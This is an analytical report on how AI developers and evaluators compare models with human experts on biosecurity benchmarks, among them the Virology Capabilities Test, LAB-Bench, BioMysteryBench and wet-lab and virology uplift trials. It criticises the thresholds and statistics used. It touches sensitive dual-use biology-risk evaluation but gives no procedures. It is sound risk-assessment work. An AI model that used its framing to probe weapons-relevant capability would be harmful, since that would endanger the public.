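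Few baselines are this careful, or at least few reports give enough detail to show it. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models, even though developers often claim "superhuman" results. They recommended that researchers choose the comparison population before recruiting, test enough people, give people and models the same items, control for effort, and report the uncertainty in both human and model scores. Later that year, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three developers' reports from that spring were inconsistent in reporting many details of their chemistry and biology tests.

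### AISI's comparisons with PhD-level scientists

AISI has applied its approach to chemistry and biology since at least 2024. In an early round, it gave five models more than 600 private questions written by experts. Human experts had web search and up to an hour to answer the same questions. Three models did about as well as the experts, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

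By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models exceeded the expert baseline on open-ended biology questions by "up to 60%" and did almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Both figures are relative to the experts' scores. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that does 60% better scores only about 61%. They scored 44% on troubleshooting, so a model that does 90% better scores about 84%.

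Relative gains are also hard to compare between tests, because the largest possible gain depends on the expert baseline. AISI's baselines range from 38% to 64%. A perfect score would be 163% better than the lowest baseline but only 56% better than the highest. Readers can calculate the relative gain from the two absolute scores, but they can't recover the scores from the gain alone.

AISI's definition of an expert is broader than "PhD-level" suggests. The baseline group consisted of people with PhDs in biology or chemistry "or equivalent professionals", and AISI's example of the latter is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may understand the risks very well but know little about laboratory technique, which some of the questions cover. If the group included many such people, practising scientists would probably score higher than the baseline.

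In a blog post headline about the report, AISI also slightly overstated the results, writing that models had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology". In the text below, AISI makes this claim only for biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up". That could mean catching up with the experts or with the models' lead in biology, and the headline is correct only if it means the second.

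The same post adds that knowledge alone is far from sufficient. AISI also has evidence that bears more directly on novices and doesn't rely on a PhD baseline. It had people with no scientific background write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses, some using models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean about 54% in the group with models.

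### A bioinformatics score above the PhD baseline

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it used a PhD baseline for one of the tests of its upper biology threshold. The test covers basic bioinformatics workflows, such as processing raw DNA or RNA sequencing data to answer a biological question. Experts drew these workflows from published papers. Anthropic reasoned that a model that can't speed up scientists at basic biology tasks is unlikely to cross the threshold.

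People with relevant PhDs scored 0.623 on the subset of tasks they had completed by then, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 on the same subset. Anthropic concluded that it was "unable to rule out that Claude performs below human experts". Taken literally, this means the model might be worse than the experts, which is an odd possibility to emphasize given that the model scored 0.109 higher.

The sentence is probably a slip. Anthropic probably meant that it could no longer use the test to show that the model was below human experts. The sentence would make sense as written if the subset was so small that the lead could be noise. With one pass-or-fail attempt per task, it would take about 140 tasks to distinguish 0.732 from 0.623 at the usual 95% level, unless someone compared the results task by task. But Anthropic gave neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error in its written findings, and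 elsewhere in the card it stated plainly that Opus 4.5 "exceeded the human baseline" on these questions.

Anthropic described Opus 4.5's improvement over the human baseline as modest and inferred that the model did not significantly accelerate bioinformatics. "Modest" is debatable, since the model lost 29% fewer marks than the PhDs. More importantly, the test measures correctness, not speed. A model that only equalled the experts but took minutes where they took a day would greatly speed up the work. To support its conclusion, Anthropic would have needed to report how long the PhDs took, or to measure how fast scientists work with and without the model.

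### Problems that defeated the whole panel

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) described a benchmark that can include questions people fail. GPQA's design avoids such questions because Rein's team used agreement among specialists to decide which answers were right, and so had to treat a question that specialists missed as suspect. BioMysteryBench takes its answers from known facts about the data, such as which gene researchers had switched off in a set of samples, or which virus a separate laboratory test had identified in a patient. These answers are known even if no expert can work them out from the data.

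Up to five experts tried each question from scratch. Anthropic classed the 76 questions that at least one expert solved as "human-solvable". It had the others checked again, removed four broken ones, and kept the remaining 23 as "human-difficult". It reports the two groups separately. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30% of the human-difficult questions, averaged over five attempts at each.

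The labels "human-solvable" and "human-difficult" are based on the panel's best answer to each problem. If every expert had a 25% chance on every problem, a panel of five would solve 76% of them, close to the 77% that Anthropic's panel solved (76 of 99). A typical expert could therefore fail on most of the "human-solvable" problems. Experts may also be able to solve some "human-difficult" problems, since five experts who each have a 20% chance of solving a problem will all fail about a third of the time. A new panel would probably solve some of the 23 "human-difficult" problems, for the same reason that new specialists would miss some of the Diamond questions.

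Anthropic ran five attempts per problem, and the models' successes on the harder group were also less repeatable. Of the human-solvable problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four of the five attempts. For the human-difficult problems, that figure fell to 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. Mythos Preview produced this analysis at Anthropic's invitation, and suggested that many of the successes on the harder problems came from lucky paths that a model can't reliably find again.

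Even so, a model that solves some of these 23 problems has done something that the panel of five experts did not. Each question's author had to show that the answer was detectable in the data, but that is much easier than finding it without knowing what to look for. Anthropic concedes that the problems nobody has solved may be impossible, so readers can't tell whether 30% is close to the highest possible score or far below it.

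## The virology and lab-skills tests: the expert average as the line

A developer whose benchmark has no passing score can use the experts' average as the threshold. Anthropic did this with two published biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and part of LAB-Bench. The rule is easy to state, and anyone can check a score against it, which readers could not do with the creative biology questions. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already above the virology threshold, and a single weak task determined the LAB-Bench result.

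### Why 22% can be an expert's score

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, many of them with images. In much of the test, the test-taker has to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio, which wrote the test, focused on methods that could be used for either research or misuse and left out overtly hazardous material.

Experts averaged 22.1%, which looks very low for specialists. Yet they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything they found helpful except AI models and colleagues, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the questions came from each expert's own area of virology. About three dozen experts took part, each answering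 only a portion of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The scoring explains much of the low average. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones. Getting most of them right earns no credit. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of answering correctly with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

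Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is p⁶, so an expert who is right about 78% of statements would get only about 22% of questions right. By the same formula, a score of 52% corresponds to about 90% of statements, and the 5% that novices score with only the internet corresponds to about 61%. Real statements are not independent and their number varies, so these figures only show the size of the effect. Still, a score of 22% on this test does not imply a worse performance than the 65% that specialists reached on GPQA.

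### Scores above the line

Anthropic used the VCT for the lower of its two biology thresholds, which concerns helping people with basic technical backgrounds. It would consider the test's threshold reached if a well-elicited model scored at least 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7, which the company had released under its ordinary safeguards, had already reached that score, and later models scored further above it.

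| Test-taker | Date of report or test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | February 2026 | 5.1% |
| Experts, average | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI models | February 2026 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| "Latest models", unnamed | May 2026 | 55–61% |

The 52.0% comes from SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it outscored every model SecureBio had tested before. The range in the last row comes from Hindustan Times, which does not name the models or say how they were tested. The range may reflect newer models or a more generous set-up, so it is weaker evidence of progress than the rise between the two Claude models.

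Scores from other developers need similar care because the test exists in several versions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, uses 101 questions that need no images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports results only on text questions, but it uses 107, after excluding 172 of the 279 it counts in the full benchmark. The expert average on that subset is 21.1%, a shift of only one point, but a model may do much better or worse when it doesn't have to read images. Beam's place among "the highest-performing models" therefore holds only for the text questions.

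Code World Model scored roughly on par with the experts, which is enough to reach the threshold under Anthropic's rule. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* adds that the model did no better than other open-source models. That comparison is relevant to whether releasing another model gives anyone new help, but the result would be the same if all the open models were dangerous.

Critics have objected to how Anthropic handled its own threshold. When it assessed Sonnet 3.7, the company said the test could no longer rule out the capability, but it then used the same threshold for later models without comment. The November 2025 entry for Opus 4.5 fits the complaint, because Anthropic gave the 22.1% threshold, the model's score and the previous best score but drew no conclusion. Readers have to go back several pages to find the general rule that once a model exceeds a rule-out threshold,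 the test can no longer rule out the capability.

The objection is a fair criticism of the reporting but a weaker one of the decision. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under the stricter safeguards that go with the lower threshold, so a virology score could not have raised the requirements further. One sentence stating that the test had ruled nothing out since Sonnet 3.7 would have explained why a model could score twice the test's threshold without consequence.

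The expert average was also probably not a cautious threshold. It presumably rests on the idea that a model weaker than a virologist can't stand in for one, but the concern is about novices, who score around 5% on their own. A model that scored 15% would have passed Anthropic's test as safe, even though its score was three times that of the novices it might help.

### Outscoring every expert

SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" of experts on the VCT, meaning it outscored everyone who took the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists.

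A percentile is harder to interpret when people answer different questions. A virologist who got three of ten questions right in her own field can't be ranked fairly against a model's average over all 322, since her ten may have been unusually hard. The fair comparison is between each expert's score and the model's score on the same questions. The percentile is then the share of experts whom the model outscores.

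Luck matters a great deal with short question sets, because a person who answers two questions and gets both right can't be beaten. This happened on another SecureBio test, World Class Biology. SecureBio also put GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on that test, but noted one exception, an expert who had answered only two questions.

The size of the panel also limits the claim. If 8% of comparable virologists were better than the model, a random panel of 36 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.92³⁶). The result is therefore consistent with roughly one comparable virologist in twelve doing better than GPT-5.5. The model also got 48% of the questions wrong, and someone relying on it would not have known which answers were fully correct.

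Refusals can distort the comparison in the other direction. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test uses the same format as the VCT for pathogens of special concern. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, while experts average 31.0%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, so if refusals count as wrong answers, it scores below 10%, far below the experts. On the few questions it answered, it outscored GPT-5.5. A model can therefore fall below the expert average because it refused to answer. Leaving out the refused questions is better for judging capability, although the remaining ones may not be typical.

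### LAB-Bench and the task that lagged

The organisation FutureHouse developed LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on the skills of a biology researcher. Anthropic chose four parts of it for the same lower threshold: FigQA, on interpreting scientific figures; ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols; SeqQA, on DNA sequences; and CloningScenarios, on planning the assembly of DNA. A well-elicited model must perform at or above human level on all four to reach the threshold.

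Opus 4.5 scored above the human baseline on ProtocolQA (0.907), SeqQA (0.852) and CloningScenarios (0.758), but below it on FigQA (0.692). The FigQA score alone put the model under the line, regardless of its scores on the other three tests.

If s is the model's score on a task and h is the human score, the rule depends only on the smallest of the four differences s − h. Suppose a model is exactly as good as people at all four tasks, and noise makes each result independently equally likely to fall on either side of the human score. The chance that all four come out at or above it is one in 16. A model therefore has to be clearly better than people on most of the tasks before it is likely to meet the rule for having caught up. This makes the rule prone to missing models that have caught up, which is the wrong kind of error for a test meant to catch dangerous models.

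Requiring all four would make sense if each skill were necessary for the harm. Figure reading probably isn't necessary, because a person with a basic technical education can read a graph or show it to a different model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants had access to several companies' models and could check one against another.

The testing conditions also leave some doubt about the shortfall, because Opus 4.5 may be able to score higher on FigQA, the one task keeping it below the threshold. Anthropic gave the model ten worked examples on each of the other three tasks but none on FigQA, where it supplied an image-cropping tool instead. It provided no search or bioinformatics tools on any of the four. These limits hardly matter for the other three tasks, where the model already scored above the line.

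*LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, requires open answers instead of multiple choice and makes models find or open the files they need. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46% lower than on the original, which leaves them room to improve. But the human scores from LAB-Bench don't apply to the new questions, so a developer that wants an expert average for LABBench2 has to measure one.

### What a high score leaves open

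These results don't establish how much a model that scores above the expert average can help someone who wants to cause harm. Ho and Berg examined that question for Epoch AI in June 2025, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for Opus 4. They reviewed biology testing at eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly overtaken experts on nearly all of the public benchmarks. They found low scores reassuring but high scores "highly ambiguous".

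They thought the VCT was much more informative than LAB-Bench because it was built around tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench, the question writers planted errors in published protocols and asked models to find them. It isn't clear that these errors resemble the mistakes people make in laboratories, and anyone planning an attack could look up the correct protocol.

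Ho and Berg then considered objections that the most sceptical biologists would raise. One is that questions on a screen can't test the manual part of tacit knowledge, such as the feel for a delicate procedure. Another is that a weapons effort needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They gave both points some weight, but replied that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests weren't strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons, but made it plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions.

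As a result, a low score on these tests can reassure developers, but a high score can't establish that a model is dangerous. Developers have usually responded by writing harder tests. When models mastered textbook facts, testers moved to questions that a search engine couldn't answer, and then to troubleshooting. Developers took a failed test as a reason to release the model, but when a model passed, they looked for another test. If this goes on, a dangerous model could pass every existing test without producing a result that anyone had agreed to act on.

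Alternatively, a company could first decide what finding would justify expensive measures, such as withholding a model, and then design a test that could produce that finding. The test would have to be much closer to the real activity, with untrained people attempting laboratory work from start to finish. It would still need a line, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a 5% success rate is alarming or whether it would take 50%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar argument by a researcher who had helped run the largest experiment of this kind. The researcher wants less effort spent on proving current systems safe and more on recognising dangerous ones.

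The strongest objection to the plan is that the models in such a test may be out of date by the time it is ready, which is roughly what happened with the experiment.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had been very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence that the model helped, and a pilot with ten, whose results slightly favoured the group with AI but were inconclusive because the sample was too small.

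For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model recovering a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

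The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This surprised most people who had made predictions. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

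The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

The AI group also did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The trial makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and these novices, but its results are compatible with both no effect and a doubling of a novice's chances of success.

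### Between the test and the bench

Participants had some of the same models that outscored virologists on written tests. Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4, on written and computational tasks. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, more than five times the score of those without it and above the experts' average. The estimate comes from only ten people, who each worked under both conditions, but the gap is large. Beginners could use the models' knowledge of virology, at least to answer written questions.

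Much less of the models' benchmark performance carried over to the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Some participants also made little use of the tools they had, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of effort is not the whole explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

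The results fit the sceptics' prediction that hands-on skill would be the barrier, but a later analysis makes this explanation less certain. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. They examined the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice made entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

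Twelve people completed the task, a success rate at the bench of 21% out of 56 or 41% out of 29. The second figure may overstate the group's manual skill, since people who planned well may have been better at everything. Even so, much of the failure occurred in the on-screen work, where the models should have been strongest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice and that models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes.

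This is the main reason the trial doesn't rule out a risk from later models. If the obstacle had been purely manual, better advice would have changed little, but some of it was bad advice, so newer models could help more. Correct answers to old questions still don't show that a new group of novices would succeed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The benchmarks still have some value after the trial. It tested models that were already above the expert line, so it doesn't show whether a model far below that line would be harmless. But we can no longer infer that a model that beats virologists on the VCT is as useful as having a virologist's help in person. The trial may also have made the models look more useful than they would be to an attacker, because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed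 the tasks separately rather than as one project. It may also have understated the models' usefulness, because a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and get more practice with them.

The cost of repeating the experiment, which METR puts at $1.9 million, is not prohibitive. Developing the VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Time is the greater difficulty, since companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR's author proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the releases in between. If a trial then found a large effect, companies could tighten the safeguards on models they still control, but they couldn't add safeguards to copies of open models that people had already downloaded.

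No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models had appeared by October of that year, but an existing forecast gives some idea of what a new result might mean. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the experiment found a fivefold gain from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. In the 2025 trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so a fivefold gain would mean that about a third of novices did. No company has adopted this forecast as a threshold, but it ties a possible result to an amount of harm, which the expert average on a written test never did.

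## Lines set by expert judgment: exam methods, computational biology and an uplift trial

The average expert score is easy to calculate, but it wasn't chosen to mark the score at which a model becomes dangerous. A developer can instead ask experts to judge what score would indicate danger. Exam boards have long used a similar approach to set passing scores. Their methods rely on what judges know about human candidates, and judges don't yet know the same things about AI models.

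### How an exam gets its pass mark

*Enhancing standard setting*, a guide for judges of medical exams, explains that with a fixed pass mark such as 50%, competent people fail when the questions are unusually hard and incompetent people pass when they are easy. The Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971, adjusts the pass mark to the difficulty of the questions.

Zieky and Perie describe the method in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. The organisers recruit judges, preferably 10 to 15, who know both the subject and the candidates. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone whose skills are right on the border between passing and failing. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can picture 100 borderline candidates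 and estimate how many would get the question right. If the estimates are far apart, one judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasoning, and all the judges may revise their estimates. Each judge's probabilities are then added up, and the average of the totals is the provisional pass mark.

Suppose a test has four questions, and the judges' average estimates of a borderline candidate's chance of answering each one correctly are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The candidate's expected score is the sum, 2.2 out of 4, so the pass mark is 55%. If next year's questions are harder and the estimates are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the pass mark falls to 35%, although the standard is the same.

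The judges will disagree, and Ricker uses the standard deviation of their totals to measure how uncertain the mark is. If three judges arrive at 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, the standard deviation is 0.4, which puts the mark between about 45% and 65%. Zieky and Perie don't think better judges would find a "true" mark, because the mark expresses the judges' opinions. Policymakers may then move the mark, depending on whether they think it is worse to pass someone who should fail or to fail someone who should pass.

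In the Contrasting Groups method, judges who know the candidates' work sort them into qualified and unqualified without seeing their test scores. The organisers then set the passing mark at the score at which half the candidates are qualified. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, they raise the mark to the score at which two-thirds are qualified. In general, if it is r times as bad, the required share is r/(r + 1). Zieky and Perie consider this the best-founded method they describe, because it is the only one that lets organisers estimate how often each kind of mistake will happen. They suggest at least 100 people in each group.

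### Nobody has seen the borderline model

To use the Angoff method for dangerous capabilities, judges would have to picture a model that is only just able to help someone carry out an attack, such as a biological one. Teachers can picture a borderline pupil because they have taught many, but nobody has observed a borderline dangerous model, so the judges would have to imagine both the model and the attack it makes possible.

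Zieky and Perie think Angoff judgments are too hypothetical to be used alone, even in schools. They want a "reality check" against the scores of real test takers, and they tell organisers to be prepared to set the mark another way if the judgments don't fit those scores. No such scores exist for a dangerous model.

The Contrasting Groups method has a worse version of the same problem. In biology, developers have many models they presume to be harmless but none shown to be dangerous, so one of the two groups is empty. The method would also need a lot of data. Under the formula for weighing mistakes, if wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one, a developer should clear a model only at scores where at least 99% of models are harmless. Estimating a share that high would take hundreds of models whose effects were known.

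Experts could instead picture a person, such as an adviser whose help would be just enough for a novice to succeed. This is easier because they have met people of varying skill, but a model's strengths are distributed differently from a person's. Someone who can plan a difficult DNA assembly can usually read a graph, but Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on LAB-Bench's cloning questions and fell short of it on figures. So the same total score can mean different things for a person and a model.

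Experts' expectations also depend on what they have seen. Zieky and Perie point out that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because judgments of what people should be able to do always rest partly on what they can do. What AI models can do changes within months, so a line that looks demanding when experts set it may be easy for the next year's models.

### Six computational biology tasks

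Anthropic used expert-drawn lines in its short-horizon computational biology tasks, which it developed with the firm Faculty.ai for its upper biology threshold. Each of the six tasks requires a model to carry out several steps of pathogen-related analysis or design, using bioinformatics software and large databases. Grading is continuous, so a partly correct result earns partial credit. Outside partners helped choose a lower and an upper bound for each task, and the lower bound served as the rule-out line.

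The system cards don't state how many experts chose the bounds, what kind of model they had in mind, or how much they disagreed. Zieky and Perie advise exam boards to record all of this, including every judge's ratings, as if someone will later have to reconstruct and defend the mark. Without such a record, an outsider can see that a model crossed a bound but can't judge whether the bound was sensible.

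In May 2025, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks. Half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the bound on a fifth task, and a substantial number were above it on the sixth. Anthropic concluded that both new models were still "substantially far away" from helping speed up this kind of work on pathogens.

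During testing, some of the tasks turned out to have leaked answers. A model could get a very high score by finding the result in the scientific literature or remembering it from training, without doing the analysis. The tasks were meant to represent work on new pathogens, for which there would be nothing to look up.

Leaked answers don't weaken the evidence from low scores, because a model that fails when the answer is available would presumably also fail when it isn't. The four low results therefore still supported Anthropic's conclusion. The high scores on the other two tasks are doubtful because they could have come from recall rather than skill. Even a carefully chosen bound doesn't remove that doubt, because the experts who chose it had to assume that the model would work the answer out.

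Anthropic said it expected to fix the leaks. It did not report in the next two Opus cards described here whether it had, so readers can't be sure that all of these models took the same test.

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 crossed the lower bound on the same three tasks as earlier models. Anthropic still considered this below the rule-out threshold for the tasks as a whole. It did not say how many bounds a model had to cross before the tasks stopped counting as evidence that it lacked the capability, but the number was evidently more than three, and perhaps all six.

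Exam boards call scoring conjunctive when a candidate has to pass every part, as models had to on LAB-Bench. Zieky and Perie warn that the least reliable part can then decide the result. Requiring all six bounds, as with LAB-Bench, makes sense only if each skill is necessary. A state weapons programme might have staff who could supply a skill the model lacks.

Three months later, Opus 4.6 became the first Claude model to cross all six lower bounds. These tasks were now saturated too, so Anthropic no longer relied on automated tests to rule out the upper threshold. It warned that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing".

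The increase from three bounds crossed to six in three months does not show how much the models improved, because a count of crossings does not measure distance from the bounds. If Opus 4.5 was just under the line on the other three tasks, a small improvement would have been enough. The upper bounds might have helped with this, but Anthropic did not mention in its written results whether any of these models had reached them. It also never explained what reaching an upper bound would mean for the decision.

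### An uplift of 1.97 against a line of 2

The second set of expert-drawn lines, also for the upper threshold, comes from an uplift trial in virology. People with PhD-level expertise had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Some could use a Claude model, while a control group had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring guide, which counts up to 18 critical failures.

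For the round with Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two thresholds in advance. It would see "an important signal of increasing model capabilities" if the group with the model scored more than twice as high as the control group, or if the model group averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures (25% of 18).

| Model | Days allowed | Average score with the model | Control group (calculated) | Uplift | Critical failures, of 18 |
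|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32× | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97× | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | – | – | 6.6 |

Each control score in the table is the model-assisted score divided by the uplift. Anthropic did not give an uplift figure in its written results for Opus 4.6.

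Opus 4.5 missed both lines, the first only narrowly. The control group scored about 0.339, so the group with the model needed more than 0.678, and it scored 0.668. Slightly more generous grading could have closed the gap.

Chance could easily have done so too. The written results don't include the number of participants, but Anthropic's other trials of this kind had about ten people per group. If this one did too, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. A result of 1.97 would then be compatible with a model well below the line or well above it. Zieky and Perie make the same point about exams, noting that a truly borderline candidate has a 50% chance of passing.

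The scores were also less certain than their three decimal places suggest. In February 2026, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 results as 0.61 and 5.6 failures, without mentioning the earlier figures or explaining the change. The revision lowers the score, so it doesn't suggest that the company had missed the model crossing the line. But the change of 0.058 is nearly six times the distance that had separated the model from the line.

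The critical failures were stronger evidence than the uplift figure that Opus 4.5 had not reached the level the experts had in mind. If the counts of ten participants had a standard deviation of two, an average of 5.8 critical failures would be about two standard errors above the line of 4.5.

Anthropic called this trial the most notable of its biology results because Opus 4.5 had been meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, and it wrote that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. It attributed much of the uncertainty to the threat model. To cross the upper threshold, a model would have to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, and Anthropic had a limited understanding of such programmes because information about them is restricted. A larger trial would have narrowed the interval around 1.97, but it would not have shown whether the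 line belonged at 2.

### A near miss with the opposite outcome

Six months earlier, a result just short of a threshold had led Anthropic to add safeguards. In a trial for its lower biology threshold, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic said that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk.

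The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53. This was within the acceptable range, about 10% below the line, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the capability out. The trial was part of its case for releasing Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In November, Opus 4.5 was 1.5% below its own line, and Anthropic decided that the model did not need the safeguards for the upper threshold.

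The two decisions are easier to reconcile once the meaning of the lines and the other evidence are considered. The line of 2.8 was supposed to mark the limit of acceptable risk, while Anthropic described the lines in the virology trial as "highly conservative". In May, Deloitte's specialists reported substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon. In November, outside testers found some increase, but in Anthropic's view it was too small to matter. Still, a reader who knew only the lines and the results would have predicted the opposite of each decision.

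Caution made sense in May because the uplift was so sensitive to the control group's score, which Anthropic reported as 25% ± 13%. If that group had averaged 22%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have been an uplift of 2.86, which is over the line.

The upper line had a different flaw. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, and no model could have reached 5. The other criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, was reachable if it meant an average score of 80%, but not if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points. Experts who set a line as a ratio need to know roughly how the control group will score, or they may choose a number that the test can't produce.

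### Two, four and three days

The time limits in the virology trial changed between rounds, so its scores are not a clean measure of progress from model to model. People using Opus 4 had two days, those using Opus 4.5 had four, and those using Opus 4.6 had three. Groups with more time scored higher, with Opus 4.5 first, Opus 4.6 second and Opus 4 last. Taken at face value, the scores imply that Opus 4.6 gave less help than Opus 4.5, although Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date.

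Extra time probably explains part of the pattern, since the control group also did better with four days (0.34) than with two (0.27). We can't tell how much, because the rounds also had different participants and nobody tested one model under two time limits. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in both cards.

In November, Anthropic dealt with it by comparing each group with its own control group. This is much better than comparing raw scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of time. Suppose two more days add 0.1 to everyone's score. A group at 0.50 with a control group at 0.27 has an uplift of 1.85. With the extra days, the scores become 0.60 and 0.37, and the uplift falls to 1.62, even though the model still adds 0.23. A developer can therefore make it harder for a model to reach a line of 2 by giving both groups more time.

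Participants in a real weapons programme would have far more than four days, so the longer trials are more realistic. But a line that experts choose for one time limit may not apply to another.

### From 4.5 critical failures to 1.8

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the line from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, or 10% of 18. Fewer failures mean a more capable model, so the new line is harder to reach. Anthropic wrote that it made the change after further analysis and consulting experts, and that the new figure better represents the bottlenecks people face when turning a complex protocol into physical work. It did not mention the line of twice the control group's score.

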